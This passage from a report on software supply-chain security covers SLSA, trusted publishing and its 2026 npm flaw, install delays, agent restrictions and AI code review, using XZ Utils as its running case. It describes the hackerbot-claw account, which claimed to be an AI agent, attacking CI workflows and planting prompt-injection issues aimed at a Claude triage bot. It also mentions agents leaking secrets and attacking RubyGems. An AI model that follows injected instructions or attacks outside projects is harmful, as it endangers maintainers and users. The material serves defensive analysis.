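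Two standards from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) build on this kind of protection. One is Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA). The original 2021 version covered both source code and builds, but version 1.0, in 2023, covered only builds. Version 1.2, in November 2025, restored source code, with four separate levels for it. At level 1, a project keeps its code in a version control system. At level 2, it also preserves the history of its protected branches and records how each revision came about. Level 3 requires the hosting platform to enforce the project's declared rules continuously, and level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change on a protected branch. XZ Utils could have formally met the level 4 requirements in 2024 with Jia Tan as one of its two trusted people.

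The other standard, the Open Source Project Security Baseline, is a checklist with three levels for projects of different sizes. Even the smallest projects should require a second login factor for sensitive access and block direct commits to the main branch. The second level adds signed releases, and the third adds approval by someone other than the author and a policy of reviewing people before they get greater permissions. Leaving the approval rule until last makes sense because most projects have only one maintainer. The signature requirement would not have exposed the XZ backdoor, because Jia Tan signed both backdoored archives with a valid key.

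### Comparing the release with the source

Lins and colleagues describe how each XZ release on GitHub came with two sets of source archives, one that GitHub generated automatically from the repository and a set of four that a maintainer uploaded by hand. Only the uploaded archives contained the altered script. A distribution that built version 5.6.0 from the repository would have received the unreadable test files but not the script that activated the backdoor.

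Building from public source therefore ensures that everything in a release was open to inspection. Whether anyone inspected it is another matter.

Reproducible builds let people check that a release came from its stated source. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source, with the same tools and instructions, gets a bit-for-bit identical file. If two people build a program separately and their files match, it is unlikely that someone tampered with either build machine. A match does not show whether the source is safe, and a fault in a tool both people used would affect both files.

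Whether rebuilding XZ would have exposed the backdoor depends on what the builders started from. Two people who each built a Debian package from Jia Tan's archive could have got identical packages, both with the backdoor. Someone who recreated the archive from the repository, as Collin did for version 5.4.5, would have found a script that differed. They would still have had to recognise that difference as a problem, because different versions of the same tools can produce harmless ones. Once a project has done the tedious work of removing the harmless differences, any that remain deserve an explanation.

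### Provenance and trusted publishing

Comparing builds requires work by someone outside the project, whereas with provenance the build service signs a record of which repository and process produced a package. Trusted publishing uses a similar link to decide who may publish. A maintainer tells the registry in advance which repository and workflow (a file of automated build steps) may publish the package. GitHub (2025) made trusted publishing generally available for npm in July 2025. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues a short-lived signed token, and npm checks it against the maintainer's settings.

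Trusted publishing removes the long-lived publishing token, the kind of token thieves used in the attacks on Nx and Cline. But provenance and trusted publishing verify only where a package came from, and attackers showed several times in 2026 that a harmful package can come from the expected source.

In May, attackers published 84 malicious packages under the identity of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. SLSA (2026) explains that the attackers' code ran inside the project's own release workflow and stole its publishing credential. The packages' provenance named the correct repository and workflow. SLSA's maintainers concluded that valid provenance had not protected anyone from this attack.

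On 1 June, more than 30 Red Hat packages containing code that steals credentials appeared on npm. According to BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, the attacker used a compromised maintainer's account to publish them from temporary branches. The main branch's protection held only because the attacker didn't need to touch that branch. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another compromised package with valid provenance in September.

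The Red Hat case suggests that only the protected branch should be able to publish. GitHub lets a project restrict its publishing credentials to that branch, so someone with ordinary write access can't reach them by editing a workflow on another branch.

*Hardening GitHub Actions Against Insider Threats* (Zanki, 2026) treats stolen credentials as an insider threat. This makes sense because these systems can't distinguish a thief from the maintainer whose account the thief is using. They also can't distinguish a malicious maintainer from an honest one. If XZ Utils had used trusted publishing, Jia Tan would have been an authorised publisher, and every signature would have been valid. Trusted publishing would have helped only if the build had also run from the public repository, which didn't contain the malicious script.

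Lins and colleagues also suggest a public log of every release, so that a project's owner can notice one they didn't make. That would help after an account theft like the one at axios. But Collin would have seen only that his co-maintainer had made a release, which was part of his co-maintainer's job.

npm has since added a way to require human approval. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) describes a token that lets an automated process submit a new version but not release it. A maintainer then has to approve the release using a second login factor. According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), the maintainer can do so only after a malware scan has finished. A thief who stole such a token from Nx or Cline could not have published with it directly. The token can still change other things, such as which existing version users get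 by default, so a project has to guard it carefully.

This is progress. The OpenJS Foundation had earlier declined to recommend trusted publishing for high-value packages, partly because npm's controls over the second login factor were incomplete. But one maintainer can still approve a release alone, and at XZ that maintainer could have been Jia Tan.

### The npm flaw disclosed in October 2026

Trusted publishing also had a flaw. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports Bloom Security's finding that npm identified an authorised repository by its name until that repository first published the package. If a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository before then, somebody else could claim the old name and gain the right to publish the package.

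Zorz (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* that Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. That averages several hundred a month each, so most were minor packages. Bloom tested the attack on a package and repositories its researchers controlled. A release made this way carried valid provenance that named the attacker's repository, so to spot the attack from the provenance, a user would have had to know which repository to expect. Myers said it is unknown whether anyone used the flaw in a real attack.

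GitHub, which owns npm, already knew about this kind of weakness. Every repository has a number that stays the same when the repository is renamed. GitHub (2026) announced in April that it was adding these numbers to the identity its workflows use to log in to cloud services, because the new owner of a recycled name might otherwise gain access. The tokens sent to npm also contained the numbers, but npm didn't check them before the first publication. Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub confirmed it three days later but didn't announce the fix until 2 October.

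A new trusted-publishing configuration now expires after 48 hours unless the repository publishes the package in that time. The first publication ties the configuration to the repository's permanent identity. Zorz notes that GitHub did not say in its statement whether it also did this for configurations already used to publish. The fix gives maintainers another reason to review publishing settings whenever a repository moves.

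### Waiting before adopting a new version

All these checks happen before or during a release. Users can also protect themselves by waiting until a version has been public for some time before installing it, and several package managers now have a setting for this. The setting checks only the version's age, so users rely on somebody else to find any problem first.

The table shows how long that took in the attacks already described, measured from publication of the harmful material until its removal or a public warning.

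| Case | Time available | Would a 7-day wait have avoided it? | Would a 30-day wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| axios, 2026 | Under 3 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Nx, 2025 | 4 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Cline, 2026 | About 8 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Copied Paperclip skills, 2026 | 22 days | No | Yes |
| XZ Utils 5.6.0, 2024 | 34 days | No | No, by four days |
| event-stream, 2018 | 52 days | No | No |

Waiting a week before installing an update works very well against stolen accounts, at least for popular packages that many people watch. It helps much less against an attacker who has prepared carefully. A month would almost have been long enough to avoid the XZ backdoor, but few users could wait that long for every update.

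The table is also based on the assumption that people would have found the problems just as quickly if everyone had waited. That is fairly plausible for axios, since outside researchers examine new packages without relying on them. It is less plausible for XZ, because Freund found the backdoor while using an affected system. The wait protects most users only if a few people use new releases first, as Debian's testers do.

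Security fixes need an exception, which should depend on a published vulnerability report and not on the release notes.

Waiting periods are particularly useful for agents. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reports Bloom's estimate that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's machine. These figures exclude the packages' dependencies. Bloom sells protection against harmful packages, so it has an interest in large numbers, but even a tenth as many would be more than most people would check by hand. A delay set in the package manager applies to every installation, whether or not the agent checks for security risks, provided the agent can't change the setting.

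### Watching what a package does

Until recently, npm automatically ran any setup scripts in the packages it installed, so a harmful package could run code before anyone used it. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) says that npm v12 blocks these scripts in a project's dependencies unless the project has allowed them. GitHub's *New pull requests dashboard is now generally available* lists npm v12 as released. The change does not check the package itself, and the package's other code still runs when a program uses it. Some packages need their scripts, and a hurried developer may approve all the scripts at once.

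Monitoring software records which files a running program opens and which computers it contacts, and raises an alert if this differs from what is normal. A date library that starts reading saved passwords, for example, is easy to recognise as a problem. But monitoring shows only what a package did during the monitoring. The XZ backdoor ran commands only from someone with a particular key, so a monitor would probably have recorded little more than the slow logins that Freund noticed.

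An alert can also come too late, as it did at the AI Security Institute. Monitoring is still useful, because the agents' runs there would have continued without it.

### Limits on agents that work in a repository

Restrictions on an agent can reduce harm even if nobody notices that the agent has been misled. Each restriction addresses a different kind of harm.

| Limit | Harm it reduces | What it leaves open |
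|---|---|---|
| An isolated machine, erased after the task | Code in a tainted project reads or deletes the operator's files | Harm to outsiders, such as the post about Scott Shambaugh |
| No standing secrets | Thieves take passwords or keys that stay valid for months, as in the attack on Nx | Misuse of a temporary credential before it expires |
| Access only to approved websites | The agent sends data to a stranger or attacks an outside project, as at myNetwork | Misuse of the approved sites |
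| Narrow permissions | A misled agent changes the main branch, a release or the project's settings | A harmful pull request that a person then merges |
| Human approval before publishing | The agent floods a registry or releases malicious code | An approver who doesn't look |

Zhu and colleagues' experiments show why the first two limits matter. Codex leaked the planted secret in almost half of the runs in which it ran a project's tests, but an agent can't leak secrets from a machine that holds none. An operator can usually arrange this in an afternoon by giving the agent a fresh machine and credentials that expire when the task ends.

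Approval before publishing would have mattered most at RubyGems. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed cyber-attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) describes the agents' work there as web-lookup tasks. Such tasks don't require publishing anything, so a person asked to approve even the first package should have been surprised.

These limits are somewhat inconvenient, since an agent that has to stop and ask is less useful overnight. An operator can reasonably let an agent edit and test code unsupervised on an isolated machine. Publishing affects strangers, though, and it happens rarely enough for a person to check each time.

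### AI review and the hackerbot-claw campaign

Projects can also use AI models to look for malicious changes. The software company Datadog does this with BewAIre, which examines the nearly 10,000 pull requests the company receives each week, including those from its own staff. A language model classifies each change as benign or malicious in two stages and explains its answer, and Datadog's security team investigates the alerts. *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper) describes how BewAIre performed against a real attacker.

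The attacker was a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw, which claimed to be an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Between 27 February and 2 March 2026 it opened 16 pull requests and two issues across nine repositories belonging to six organisations. It targeted automated workflows, including ones that use language models, without trying to earn anyone's trust first.

BewAIre flagged the first malicious pull request to Datadog 33 seconds after it appeared, but the project's automatic workflow had run the attacker's command 16 seconds before the alert. That attempt failed. Eighteen minutes later the account tried again, and the command worked because nobody had yet repaired the workflow. Datadog merged a repair about eleven hours after the first attempt.

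Ordinary restrictions kept the damage small. The attacker added a new branch with a harmless commit, but Datadog's rules protected the main branch and the tags that mark releases. Datadog had also barred automated workflows from creating or approving pull requests, and the workflow held no critical secrets. AI review gave Datadog early warning, and the restrictions contained the attack after it had succeeded.

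The account then opened two issues containing instructions meant to mislead a Claude-based workflow that sorts incoming reports. Claude identified both as attacks and carried on with its task. Hamsen and colleagues found that even if Claude had followed the instructions, the workflow could not have reached sensitive secrets or changed the code.

They had good reason to check, because a model that reviews code has to read text written by the contributor, and that text can contain instructions aimed at the model. They cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of a successful injection against Claude Opus 4.6, and 40.7% against the older Sonnet 4.5. Newer models resist better, but a project shouldn't allow anything just because a model approved it. They recommend giving the model only the tools it needs, keeping secrets out of its reach, and treating its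 output with as much suspicion as text from a stranger.

The episode is weak evidence of how well AI review would detect long-term deception. Hamsen and colleagues don't give the share of malicious changes that BewAIre misses or the share of legitimate ones it flags. The attacks it caught were also crude, and the account put its own name in some of them. A test on famous past attacks wouldn't resolve the question either, since the model's training data may include descriptions of them.

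Which projects could use such a system would depend on its false-alarm rate. At Datadog's volume, a rate of 1% would produce about 100 mistaken alerts a week, which would keep a security team busy. A small project with ten pull requests a week would get one mistaken alert about every ten weeks, which most volunteers could manage. The greater danger for the small project is that its maintainer stops reading changes the model has passed.

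At XZ, a model that reviewed pull requests would have faced the same unreadable test files as a human reviewer, and it would not have seen the script in the archive. It would have had a better chance of catching the change that quietly disabled one of XZ's protections, because that flaw was in readable text, though Collin had apparently overlooked it.

### Human-certified modules

A more ambitious proposal is to check components before agents may use them. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) describes a catalogue of reusable software modules that human reviewers have certified. Agents that assemble software could choose only from it.

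A module would go through four stages. Automated tools would first check its dependencies, its provenance and whether its build is reproducible. Human auditors would then look at sensitive code and consider how someone might abuse it. Next, reviewers would run the module in an isolated environment to see how it behaves. Finally, the catalogue would publish it with an assurance level and a machine-readable description of what it accepts, produces and depends on.

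Some of this would have helped against the XZ backdoor. The first stage might have exposed the altered script if the check had compared the archive with the repository. Enyedi also expects that running the module in isolation would keep malicious build steps from being certified. This is too optimistic for a backdoor that responded only to a particular key. Certification would also apply to only one version, so reviewers would have had to repeat the work for each XZ release to catch the backdoor.

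The proposal is untested, and Enyedi doesn't estimate its cost. Some invented figures illustrate the scale. About 13,000 npm packages have more than a million downloads a month. If each had six releases a year and a human review took ten hours, the reviews would take 780,000 hours a year, or the full-time work of more than 400 people. That would cover only the most popular packages in one registry, leaving out millions of others. Enyedi acknowledges that certifying thousands of modules is an unsolved problem, and that it isn't clear where automated checks could replace people.

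Volunteers would also have to make their builds reproducible, document their interfaces and answer the auditors' questions. Enyedi offers the Azure Verified Modules catalogue as a precedent, but it has Microsoft's engineers to do such work. If a lone maintainer couldn't spare the time, agents would stop using the package, however good it was. Companies that want certified modules should therefore pay for the review and do the paperwork themselves. Otherwise the scheme would add to the overwork that made Collin's project vulnerable.

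An option that takes less work already exists for Rust. Lins and colleagues point to Cargo Vet, a tool that compares a project's dependencies with a list of audits by people or organisations the project trusts. One company can audit a version and others can rely on the result, with no work from the package's maintainer. This gives less assurance than Enyedi's four stages, but the people who benefit from the check do the work.
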